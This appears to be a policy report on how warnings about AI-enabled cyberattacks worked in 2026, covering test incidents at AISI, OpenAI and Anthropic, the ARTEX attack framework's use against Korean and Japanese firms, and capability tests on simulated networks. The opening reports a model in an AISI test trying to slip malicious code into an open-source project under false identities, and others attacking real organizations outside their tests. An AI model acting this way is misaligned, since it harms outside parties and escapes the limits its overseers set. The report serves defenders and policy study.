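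From July 25 to 28, models in hacking tests at the UK's AISI took actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Staff had deliberately given the models internet access, which was then standard practice for these tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took nearly all of the actions. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a maintainer refused it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of July 28, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Before publishing the report on August 4, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had approached. AISI found no resulting harm.

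Google and Meta disclosed incidents of their own that summer. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. Anthropic's experience suggests how these could have stayed hidden, since neither the company nor the victims it reached had noticed anything until the company went looking. But Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the four it already knew about.

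### How quickly the warnings went out

The table brings the dates together. "Cut off" means that the developer or tester banned the accounts or stopped the tests.

| Case | Attack began | Detected | Cut off | Affected parties told | Authorities told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Not given | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic | Over the next ten days | In the same ten days, "as appropriate" | In the same ten days, unnamed | November 13, 2025 |
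| Mexican government | Late December 2025 | Late February 2026, by Gambit | After Gambit's findings | Before April 10, 2026 | Unclear | February 25, 2026; full report April 10 |
| OpenAI test, Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | By July 16, by Hugging Face; July 19, by OpenAI | July 19–20 | July 20 | Law enforcement, by July 16, by Hugging Face | July 16 and 21 |
| Three Anthropic tests | April 2026 (earliest) | July 24 | July 23 | From July 27 | None mentioned | July 30 |
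| Fourth Anthropic test | January 2026 | August | Run already over | By September 9 | None mentioned | September 9 |
| AISI test | July 25, 2026 | July 28 | July 28 | By August 4 | None mentioned | August 4 |

The July 11 date for the Hugging Face hacking comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face itself says the hacking began on July 9, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

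Once a developer knew that a model had attacked someone during one of its own tests, it usually told the victim quickly. OpenAI took about a day, and Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to send its first notices. Detecting the attacks took far longer. OpenAI took eight days, while Anthropic took about three months for the oldest of its first three incidents and at least six months for the fourth. Earlier searches of the logs could have saved months in these cases, but faster legal clearance would have made little difference.

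These notices also needed to achieve less than a warning about a criminal. The developer could stop the attack by stopping the test, and no other victims were about to be attacked. The remaining work was cleanup, above all replacing stolen credentials. The GTG-1002 attackers were still at large after the bans, so a slow or incomplete notice could have harmed the victims more.

These accounts rarely mention national CSIRTs. OpenAI's description of its response mentions lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two research organizations, JFrog and Hugging Face. Anthropic mentions Irregular, PyPI and the affected organizations, and AISI mentions GitHub, its users and other affected parties. AISI's account recommends the NCSC's free early warning service to readers but doesn't say whether AISI told the NCSC about the incident. AISI is part of the British government, so it may well have done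 so internally. The "authorities" that Anthropic told about GTG-1002 may also have included a CSIRT. Whether OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI had a legal duty to report depends on the country and the kind of incident.

Hugging Face reported the incident to the police, but the outcome is uncertain. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), and The Record noted that Hugging Face might withdraw its complaint now that it knew who was responsible. CISA's most visible response was voluntary guidance on how to contain models during tests, which it published in October with the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department center. The guidance may prevent some future incidents, but it came too late to help anyone affected in July.

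### Threat reports

Developers also publish threat reports on how criminals and state-backed groups have misused their models. Malpedia, a research catalogue of malware and related publications, lists such reports from Anthropic for August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026. The November report covers one group, while the September report carries labels for 37, though not all of them are necessarily hackers.

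A report that covers so many groups can show a CSIRT which methods are spreading, but it comes too late to stop most of the campaigns it describes. The whole Mexican campaign took place in the nine and a half months between the last two reports in that list. Other countries had to learn about it from Gambit and the press. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national team, published a summary for its own readers. A foreign CSIRT can pass on a warning this way when nobody has contacted it directly.

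Reports on a single incident appear sooner, but the first ones often contain little detail. Fortune (2026) described AI executives pressing OpenAI for more information within days of its July 21 announcement. The company promised a technical report but gave no date. A week later Hugging Face released a detailed reconstruction of the attack, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI's eventual technical report was much fuller, with a timeline that gives many of the agents' actions to the minute. On October 23, AISI (2026) and Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), likewise followed up on the July test by analyzing why the model had behaved as it did.

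Defenders need the first few facts early and can wait for the explanation. One hostname and its owner's name on July 17 would have helped Hugging Face's investigators more than a full timeline weeks later. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common standard for these early alerts, so that developers would not have to decide what to include each time.

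## How did warning work in the ARTEX attacks?

ARTEX, the framework behind many of the intrusions of fall 2026, runs on the attacker's server and works with almost any language model, so no developer could stop it by closing the attacker's accounts or ending its own test, as developers could in the earlier cases. Warnings had to come from victims, financial regulators, security companies and national teams. By October 2, South Korean bodies were passing the attacker's addresses to thousands of companies. The FBI's first public alert came six weeks later.

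### A free tool for any model

ARTEX automates penetration tests, which are mock attacks. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents works through the steps. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints most of the FBI's November 13 alert, which lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that operators can connect. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' servers that researchers examined. They are cheap, and the FBI notes that they showed no visible guardrails when the operator presented the work as penetration testing.

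A Chinese security engineer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. The FBI dates the release to July, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates it to August. July fits the other dates better, because the FBI reports that the project collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) within ten weeks, and the developer withdrew it on October 8, ten weeks after July 30.

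The withdrawal came after reports of abuse, for which the developer denied responsibility. It removed only the original copy. Other people had already made versions and archives, and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO, was also in circulation.

Researchers can estimate how widely people use ARTEX by counting the control consoles (the web pages from which operators run it) that are visible on the internet. On October 8, Kim and Choi (2026), in *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)*, reported hundreds of servers worldwide. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 exposed consoles by early November. ThreatRoundup, in *FBI* (2026), counted 8,427 from June 1 to November 24, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. The other 831 appeared before it, which is consistent with the early reports of hundreds.

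These numbers don't show growth over time, because the largest counts every console seen over almost six months and Censys's probably covers a shorter period. They also include some consoles that belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and miss those that attackers keep behind a firewall. But about 90% of the consoles in the longest count appeared after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal didn't stop people from installing the tool. News of the attacks may have attracted some of them.

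### South Korea shared the attacker's addresses

Starting in late September, an attacker stole customer data from South Korean banks and other lenders. Lee (2026), in *IP 바꿔가며 동시다발 침투···AI까지 동원한 금융권 해킹 '비상'*, counted seven victims by October 4. Five days later, Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the attacker had targeted at least nine banks. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, writes that the attacker broke into systems including a service that brokers use to check on loan applications and one that supported employees who work from their phones.

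According to the FBI, the attacker took the data of about 67,000 people. Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 of them, Shinhan Bank 25,000, and KB Kookmin Bank 119. The total could rise because CrowdStrike, a security company that investigated the campaign, could not confirm how many organizations the campaign had affected.

The financial authorities had obtained the attacker's internet addresses, and on October 2 they gave a first list to the science ministry and to KISA, the agency that runs the country's internet incident response center. Choi (2026) reports in *과기정통부·KISA, '금융권 해킹 공격자 IP' 민간 5900여곳에 두차례 전파* that the ministry and KISA immediately sent the list to about 5,900 companies in many industries through KISA's threat-sharing system. They sent a second list on October 5. KISA also asked the cloud companies that hosted some of the addresses to help contain the damage.

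The financial regulator had sent IP addresses to about 500 financial firms by October 4. *금감원 "금융권 노린 해킹 IP 33개 확인"⋯국내외 여러 국가서 포착* (Lim, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 33 addresses by October 6, or 28 without duplicates. Firms had until October 8 to block the addresses, search their logs for them and check their internet-facing systems. The government also published an alert on October 6 telling customers of the breached firms to watch for phishing and loan scams.

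This was fast, since the campaign had been running for less than two weeks on October 2. The process needed only the banks' own records, so nobody had to know that an AI agent was involved or which model it used. It also helped that the attacker reused addresses. Lee describes repeated attempts from the same address, and CrowdStrike later linked all the attacks it studied to a single address.

It is harder to tell how many break-ins the lists prevented. Few new victims became public after October 4, but the attacker may have stopped for other reasons, and some firms may not have noticed a theft yet.

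Slightly later, on October 5, *"해킹 비상 한국, 이제 시작"...보안전문가들 CSF 구축 등 해법 제시* (Bang, 2026) named the tool as ARTEX and reported that electronics, airline and construction companies had begun checking their own systems. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) followed two days later. Private researchers therefore publicly explained the attacks before any government did, but the authorities had already distributed the most urgent facts.

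### Japan worked out the cause in stages

JPCERT/CC, Japan's national team, had less information. On October 8, after a series of data breaches around September, it published an alert, *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026). In it, the team admitted that organizations were not sharing enough technical information and that its own understanding was limited and fragmentary. The alert described several attack methods and listed some suspicious addresses, but it did not mention AI or ARTEX.

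Explaining the attacks took another two weeks. On October 14, the security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae inferred from victims' logs that AI had probably carried out the attacks. The next day, JPCERT/CC's *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026) confirmed this from the attackers' servers, where the team had found traces of them taking apart Android apps to look for weaknesses in the systems behind the apps. JPCERT/CC was also contacting likely targets directly. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) identified ARTEX on October 19. JPCERT/CC added ARTEX to the alert on October 23, with two similar frameworks, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI.

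That update listed nine addresses for attacks with such frameworks, and *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起* (Akinai, 2026) gives the dates when each was active. The earliest was active from September 23, a month before publication. Seven have end dates, all between October 17 and 20. Companies that blocked those seven on October 23 were therefore probably blocking servers that the attackers had already abandoned, although the end dates may partly reflect when JPCERT/CC finished its analysis. The list was still useful for searching old logs. Six of the addresses were already active on October 8 and remained active for another 9 to 12 days, so publishing them in the first alert would have been much more useful if JPCERT/CC had known about them then.

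A list of attacking addresses can miss the next attack even if it is published quickly. On the night of October 8, hours after the first alert, someone attacked through a smartphone app's connection to its server from an address that differed from a published one only in its last number. Some attackers also imitated the genuine app's traffic or connected through home internet lines. The October 8 alert also included advice on protecting these app connections, which would have remained more useful than the addresses.

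The figures for Japan describe different things:

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae | Japanese companies targeted from one ARTEX server | About 20, nine of them in the same industry |
| GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae | Further AI attack servers aimed at Japanese companies | 6 |
| TrendAI | Organizations that attackers had probed for weaknesses, in a study not limited to ARTEX | At least 19, of which 16 or more in Japan |
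| JPCERT/CC and foreign security companies | Servers suspected of AI-driven attacks worldwide | About 1,000 |

The TrendAI figures come from TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), which also describes a system of 44 cooperating agents. The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Japan-Led Probe Flags 1,000 Servers as Suspected AI Attack Infrastructure* (2026).

The closest figure to a count of successful ARTEX breaches is eight, the number of targeted companies that disclosed a breach in September or October, according to eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) and ＠IT's *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (2026). These companies' presence among the targets makes a connection to ARTEX likely but doesn't prove it. Toshio Nawa, an expert interviewed by ＠IT, warned that a rise in disclosures doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks.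 Some companies were reporting older intrusions they had only just discovered, and a breach at one supplier can lead several of its customers to make announcements.

The clustering by industry matters more for warning than the totals do. GMO's researchers concluded that the attackers chose a country and a sector for each campaign and set up a separate server for it. If so, the first victim in a sector can give its competitors a useful warning, provided it discloses the attack within days.

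### The alerts in Europe and the United States

Martin says ARTEX was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October, but doesn't give the day or say what the attackers accessed. CERT-EU may have warned the EU's other institutions under a restrictive Traffic Light Protocol label, which would leave no public trace. The delay between the intrusion and any warning therefore can't be measured.

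Spies were also using ARTEX by then. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) appeared on October 29, and ThreatRoundup reports that the campaign attacked more than 200 organizations. Microsoft attributed an attack on ConnectWise, which makes IT management software, to Chinese state-backed hackers using ARTEX. The hackers then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 systems belonging to ConnectWise customers.

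The FBI's alert on November 13 brought these cases together and added technical details. Its best-known figure, privileged access in under three hours, comes from another source and applies to "some intrusions". The FBI gives no average. Privileged access usually makes data theft much easier, but it does not mean that data was stolen.

The FBI's alert came 37 days after CrowdStrike's report on South Korea. The FBI may have spent part of that time verifying information, but much of the alert rests on research that others had already published. It may also have warned some targets privately before it went public. The FBI later wrote on X that it had issued the alert because Americans needed to protect themselves as the end of the year approached, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). An FBI official also had to explain that ARTEX had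 no apparent connection to that week's problems at JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft Outlook and other large organizations.

The NCSC's post on November 24 named ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention and also listed Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. CISA followed in early December. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency had found intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and wanted organizations to authorize emergency measures in advance.

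On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to agent frameworks in general. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a list of 102 addresses and several signs to search for, such as the word "artex" in the label a program sends to a server, or multiple accounts created within seconds. The FBI told readers to check the addresses before blocking them, because cloud companies reassign them to new customers.

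The next table shows the time from the earliest known misuse to each public warning and to South Korea's first distribution to companies. The FBI dates the misuse only to "at least August 2026", so the lower figure for each delay counts from August 31 and the higher one from August 1. If misuse began before August, every delay was longer than the higher figure.

| Date in 2026 | Sender | Recipients | What was new | Delay in days |
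|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2 | South Korea's science ministry and KISA | About 5,900 companies | Attacker addresses | 32–62 |
| October 8 | JPCERT/CC | Public | Methods and addresses | 38–68 |
| October 15 | JPCERT/CC | Public | Confirmation that attackers used AI | 45–75 |
| October 23 | JPCERT/CC | Public | ARTEX by name, nine more addresses | 53–83 |
| November 13 | FBI | Public | Overview of ARTEX attacks worldwide | 74–104 |
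| November 24 | NCSC | Public | Five other frameworks, advice on basics | 85–115 |
| By December 3 | CISA | Public | Advice on faster containment | Up to 94–124 |
| December 5 | FBI | Public | 102 addresses, wider range of tools | 96–126 |

The delays make South Korea's response look slower than it was, because the attacks on its banks began only in late September. They are a fairer measure of the warning system as a whole, because attackers had ARTEX for at least a month before any of these warnings. It is unclear whether anyone recognized at the time that the August attackers were using ARTEX.

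### What AI developers could have contributed

The attacker in the South Korean case mainly connected ARTEX to DeepSeek v4.1-flash. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's Claude Code. Those prompts would have gone to whoever hosted GLM or Grok, not necessarily to Anthropic, so a report that an attacker "used Claude Code" doesn't establish that Anthropic could have seen the attack.

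But CrowdStrike also describes requests to Claude itself. The attacker asked where criminals sell stolen Korean data and wanted help finding Telegram groups that trade in it. The attacker also asked for a résumé, with an age, a university and a home city that were probably the attacker's own. If a Claude model handled these requests, Anthropic had evidence of the crime and a good lead on who committed it. CrowdStrike found the same material only because the attacker had left folders on a server open to the internet.

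Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, and none of these sources mentions a developer reporting or blocking the activity, though one may have closed an account without announcing it. If the attackers ran DeepSeek's model on their own machines, DeepSeek had no record of the attacks. But the FBI's emphasis on low cost suggests that many were paying someone to host it. Those hosts would have had the prompts, and a CSIRT that knew an ARTEX server's address could have asked for them.

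Developers had a better chance to intervene in another campaign, which Amazon described on the day of the FBI's November alert. Greig reports that groups linked to China used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then used the stolen keys to pay for the next round of theft. A developer can notice when someone suddenly starts using a customer's key to send hacking commands. It can then revoke the key, which interrupts the attack, and warn the customer, who may not know about the theft.

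### Would an earlier warning have helped?

The NCSC thinks good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen, because the frameworks exploit familiar weaknesses. Several of the Japanese experts took a similar view in early October, before anyone had publicly tied ARTEX to the attacks in Japan. Hiroshi Kawaguchi said the flaws and bad settings had been there for months or years, and Sen Ueno argued that blaming AI distracts from the real causes. If they are right, an earlier alert about ARTEX would mostly have added urgency to advice that organizations already had.

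A specific warning is more useful than that suggests, because a large company has hundreds of systems and rarely protects them all equally well. The attackers often went for ones that seemed minor, such as the broker service and the employee system in South Korea. In its first alert, JPCERT/CC told companies to check internal management systems and data analysis tools, and the FBI's later advice covered supplier portals and the servers behind mobile apps. With this information in mid-September, security staff would have known where to look first, even if nobody yet knew the name of the tool.

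Knowing the tool's name would have helped in a different way, because defenders can test a public tool themselves. The Dutch NCSC did so in its laboratory, where ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a platform for storing code, in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). The report appeared on November 29, but a national team could have run much the same test in August and published the traces that ARTEX leaves. It would have been hard to know which tool to test, though, because ARTEX was then one of many new hacking projects on GitHub.

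Criminal markets may also have provided an earlier signal. Motoki Nishio told ＠IT that credentials for nearly all the Japanese victims had gone on sale shortly before the attacks. If that is right, someone watching those sales could have warned the companies without knowing anything about AI, and changing the passwords would have blocked at least one way into their systems.

None of this would have helped an organization whose staff found the intrusion the next morning. ARTEX is noisy enough to set off alarms, but the FBI cautions that its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. The December advice from CISA and the FBI therefore concentrates on the victim's own network. It advises organizations to decide beforehand who may cut off systems, and to let software revoke stolen credentials automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. These measures can stop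 an attack by a previously unknown framework, and logs from the attack can serve as the first warning for other organizations.

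## Can governments be warned before a new capability is used?

The ARTEX warnings came only after attackers had their first victims. A government can sometimes learn of a danger earlier by testing how well new models can hack before most attackers have models as capable. In 2026, such tests gave British organizations some months to prepare for what attackers might soon be able to do, though the tests could not show who the attackers or their targets would be, or when the attacks would come.

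### From a test to new advice

A capability warning begins when a developer or public institute tests a model before or soon after its release. The tester passes the result to a cyber agency, which decides whether its advice to companies and public bodies is still good enough.

In Britain, AISI runs the tests and the NCSC gives the advice, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes. The NCSC also gets involved before a test starts. According to Constantin, it reviewed the design of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. Knowing the design can help the NCSC judge how closely the simulated network resembles the networks it advises on.

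In the most recent case, AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, just before OpenAI released the model in mid-November. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" on its own scale. AISI and the NCSC published their posts on December 1, 18 days after the tests ended. By then customers had been able to use the model for about two weeks, although their version had the safeguards that AISI had switched off for its tests. The NCSC may well have seen the results before publishing its post.

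Few countries have their own testing institute, and a national team without one has to trust a company's account of its own product. For example, NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* relied on Anthropic's description when it reported that Claude Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks.

### Results on simulated networks

AISI's first widely reported network of this kind, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, from scouting the network to gaining full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A second network, Cooling Tower, includes systems that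 control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial ones. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in May.

Zero Energy imitates a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that network, no planted route.

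| Results published | Model | Network | Attempts that took over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first version | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
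| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The December results are much clearer, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. The median time and cost of a success also fell quickly, from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

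Even a success rate of three in ten should worry defenders, because an attacker can try many networks. An attacker who targeted 100 networks like The Last Ones could expect to take over about 30.

Real networks would usually be harder to attack. Nobody was defending the simulated ones, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model started with access to the network, so those results don't show whether it could break in from outside. In Zero Energy, a configuration mistake gave the models more initial internal access than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. KBY Technologies notes that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

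The tests can also understate what an attacker could do. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would probably have had more success.

AISI also estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time within a fixed budget, measuring length by how long the task takes human experts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate means almost a threefold increase and the faster one almost sixfold, so an agency that planned on the November figure would have expected dangerous skills much too late. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both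 trends. AISI couldn't measure by how much, because its test set contained only six tasks of eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them.

A test that new models always pass gives no warning of the next advance. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test. Models solved it the first time the institute used it, though AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to stay useful for much longer. The NCSC therefore saw no intermediate result, such as a model succeeding once in ten attempts, that would have suggested reliable success was close.

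### What the NCSC changed

In a post on December 1, the NCSC used the Zero Energy result to advise organizations that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, so they may need to reconsider risks they had accepted. It advised technical staff to prioritize systems connected to the internet, then old systems, then the rest of the network. It said an organization should know which of its systems are exposed, maintain them fast enough, and be able to detect an intruder, isolate the affected system and recover it. The NCSC also suggested moving many of the exposed systems behind a company's private network or a login service.

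The agency said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those without the basic protections set out in its Cyber Essentials scheme. It also thought that defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

The NCSC acknowledged that little of the advice was new. In April, AISI had recommended security updates, access controls and logging. In June, the Five Eyes had told executives to disconnect systems that didn't need outside access, replace unsupported ones and patch faster. The main change in the December post was that it called for patching within hours instead of days. That still gives a company that had put off replacing an old server a reason to reconsider.

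A government can also use the time to protect its own systems. Martin describes Project DROMOS, in which British officials used advanced AI to search government networks for weaknesses. They planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where they found hundreds of possible problems, some critical. The NCSC is now setting up a £70 million center to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. In the United States, CISA has told federal agencies to rank vulnerabilities by urgency and fix some in less than three days.

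### What had happened by December

The best-known capability warning of the year was the Five Eyes statement of June 22, which gave a timeline of months, not years. According to The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI’s threat to cybersecurity*, the agencies expected advanced models to transform attack and defense and to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use.

The change in defense was visible first. Software makers released patches at record rates over the summer, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone. The NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* had correctly warned organizations to get ready for this.

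The rise in attacks was harder to see, even for the NCSC. On November 3, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, while officials said that exploitation had not yet grown in line with the number of newly found flaws. The agency later said that AI-driven attacks had already been increasing for about two months by then. The officials' statement and the later account can both be true, because the attack frameworks mostly exploited old flaws. But an agency can still be slow to notice a rise it predicted, because it depends on victims to report attacks.

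An older NCSC assessment, covering the period to 2027, came closer than the Five Eyes statement to describing how the attacks grew. The NCSC judged that AI hacking tools would very probably spread and give more states and other attackers the means to break in.

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* later extended the agency's forecast to 2028. Martin reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by that year, and expects China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. The ransomware forecast remains untested, but the one about China seems likely to hold, given the espionage campaigns of 2025 and 2026. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.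 That also seems likely to hold, since the thieves who used ARTEX in South Korea wanted customer data, as earlier bank hackers did.

### How much time early access gives defenders

A developer can give defenders more time by letting them use a new model before most other people. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it considered too powerful for general release. The company announced Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program, along with the model (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI, a research group, puts the initiative at more than $100 million and says it aims to protect the most critical software. Defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers have a model that can find them.

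The head start ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model reaches similar skill. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that this takes six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), while AISI estimates four to six. The table applies both estimates, counting from April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and from the last day of AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

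| Skill | First shown by | Open models catch up, at 4–6 months | Open models catch up, at 6–7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a small, weakly defended network | April 7, 2026 | August 7 to October 7, 2026 | October 7 to November 7, 2026 |
| Taking over a better protected one | November 13, 2026 | March 13 to May 13, 2027 | May 13 to June 13, 2027 |

By these estimates, the time defenders had to prepare after Mythos Preview had run out by early November. Organizations that read the NCSC's December post have between three and six and a half months to prepare for open models that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did. The actual time is shorter by the number of months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, because the earlier model also solved Zero Energy.

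Developing a patch can take up most of the time before open models catch up, and users are no safer until they install it. If a software maker with early access on April 7 needed 90 days to find and fix a flaw, its customers would have 93 to 124 days to install the patch before open models caught up, by Epoch AI's estimate, or 32 days at the low end of AISI's range. Attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old version, so customers who are slow to install the patch may be in more danger after its release than before.

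These dates are rough. An open model that matches a closed one on a benchmark may do worse on a real network, and attackers with stolen or resold access to a closed model don't have to wait. Other developers can also catch up sooner than open models do, as GPT-5.5 did when it matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI could at least monitor GPT-5.5 and close accounts, which no one can do with an open-weight model. A guest commentary from the think tank RUSI concluded that Mythos Preview belonged to a class of models likely to spread, and could not be treated as a single model to contain.

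Skeptics cited by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. They may be right that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the lack of a catastrophe could also mean that OpenAI's safeguards worked, or that criminals need a few months to adopt a new model. Early access also doesn't help organizations that can't get it, including those in countries where the US government restricts sales.

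### Alarms without a victim or a date

The Five Eyes statement named no attacker, target or date, and the agencies probably had none to give. A bank that read it in June had to choose which systems to fix first without any sign of an imminent attack.

Such warnings also become easy to ignore when they come often. Between April and December 1, AISI, the NCSC and its Five Eyes partners published at least seven warnings or test results about AI hacking, most with similar advice. The messages were sometimes hard to reconcile. In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, as Martin reported. In November the agency said in its annual report that the underlying advantage would stay with defenders if they invested in using it. Both can be true, since Chismon was describing the present, but a manager with a limited budget could take either as the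 official view.

A capability test can produce a much more specific warning when the model finds a flaw in a real product. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including a database system. Irregular is telling the makers exactly what to fix. The public report omits the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in products people use, so a national CSIRT would have to get those details privately before it could warn anyone.

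## What should a warning say, and how sure must its sender be?

Security staff who receive a warning have to decide whether it concerns them, where to search and what to change first. The most helpful details are those they can check against their own records, such as the kind of system under attack, the dates, the attackers' methods and any traces left behind. Staff also need to know how sure the sender is, because a mistaken warning can lead thousands of people to search for a nonexistent intruder.

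### Which traces last

In 2013 the security researcher David Bianco ranked the traces of an attack by how hard they are for the attacker to change, and called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. The table lists them from hardest to easiest. The examples for the top three levels come from the FBI's ARTEX alerts.

| Level | Example | What the attacker must do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| TTPs | Getting in with leaked VPN credentials, then creating an administrator account | Find another way to reach the same goal |
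| Tools | ARTEX itself | Switch to another framework |
| Network and host artifacts | The word "artex" in the label a program sends to a server | Edit a setting or a line of code |
| Domain names | The name of a control server | Register another name |
| Internet addresses | The address of a rented server | Rent another server |
| File fingerprints | The fingerprint of a malicious program | Change one byte of the file |

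AI agents can make information at the lower levels expire sooner. A model can rewrite a program between victims, and PROMPTFLUX was meant to rewrite itself every hour. New addresses are also easy to get. In ARTEX intrusions, the FBI saw attackers allocate new ones, apparently inside cloud accounts they had broken into. Often there is no malicious file to fingerprint. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a CrowdStrike figure that 79% of the attacks detected in 2025 used no malware.

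They therefore want warnings to focus on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), especially "invariant behaviors", the steps an attacker can't skip without giving up the goal. A thief who wants a customer database has to read it and send it somewhere, whatever the code looks like. But the same report predicts that agents will vary their tactics, which would make warnings about TTPs less useful too.

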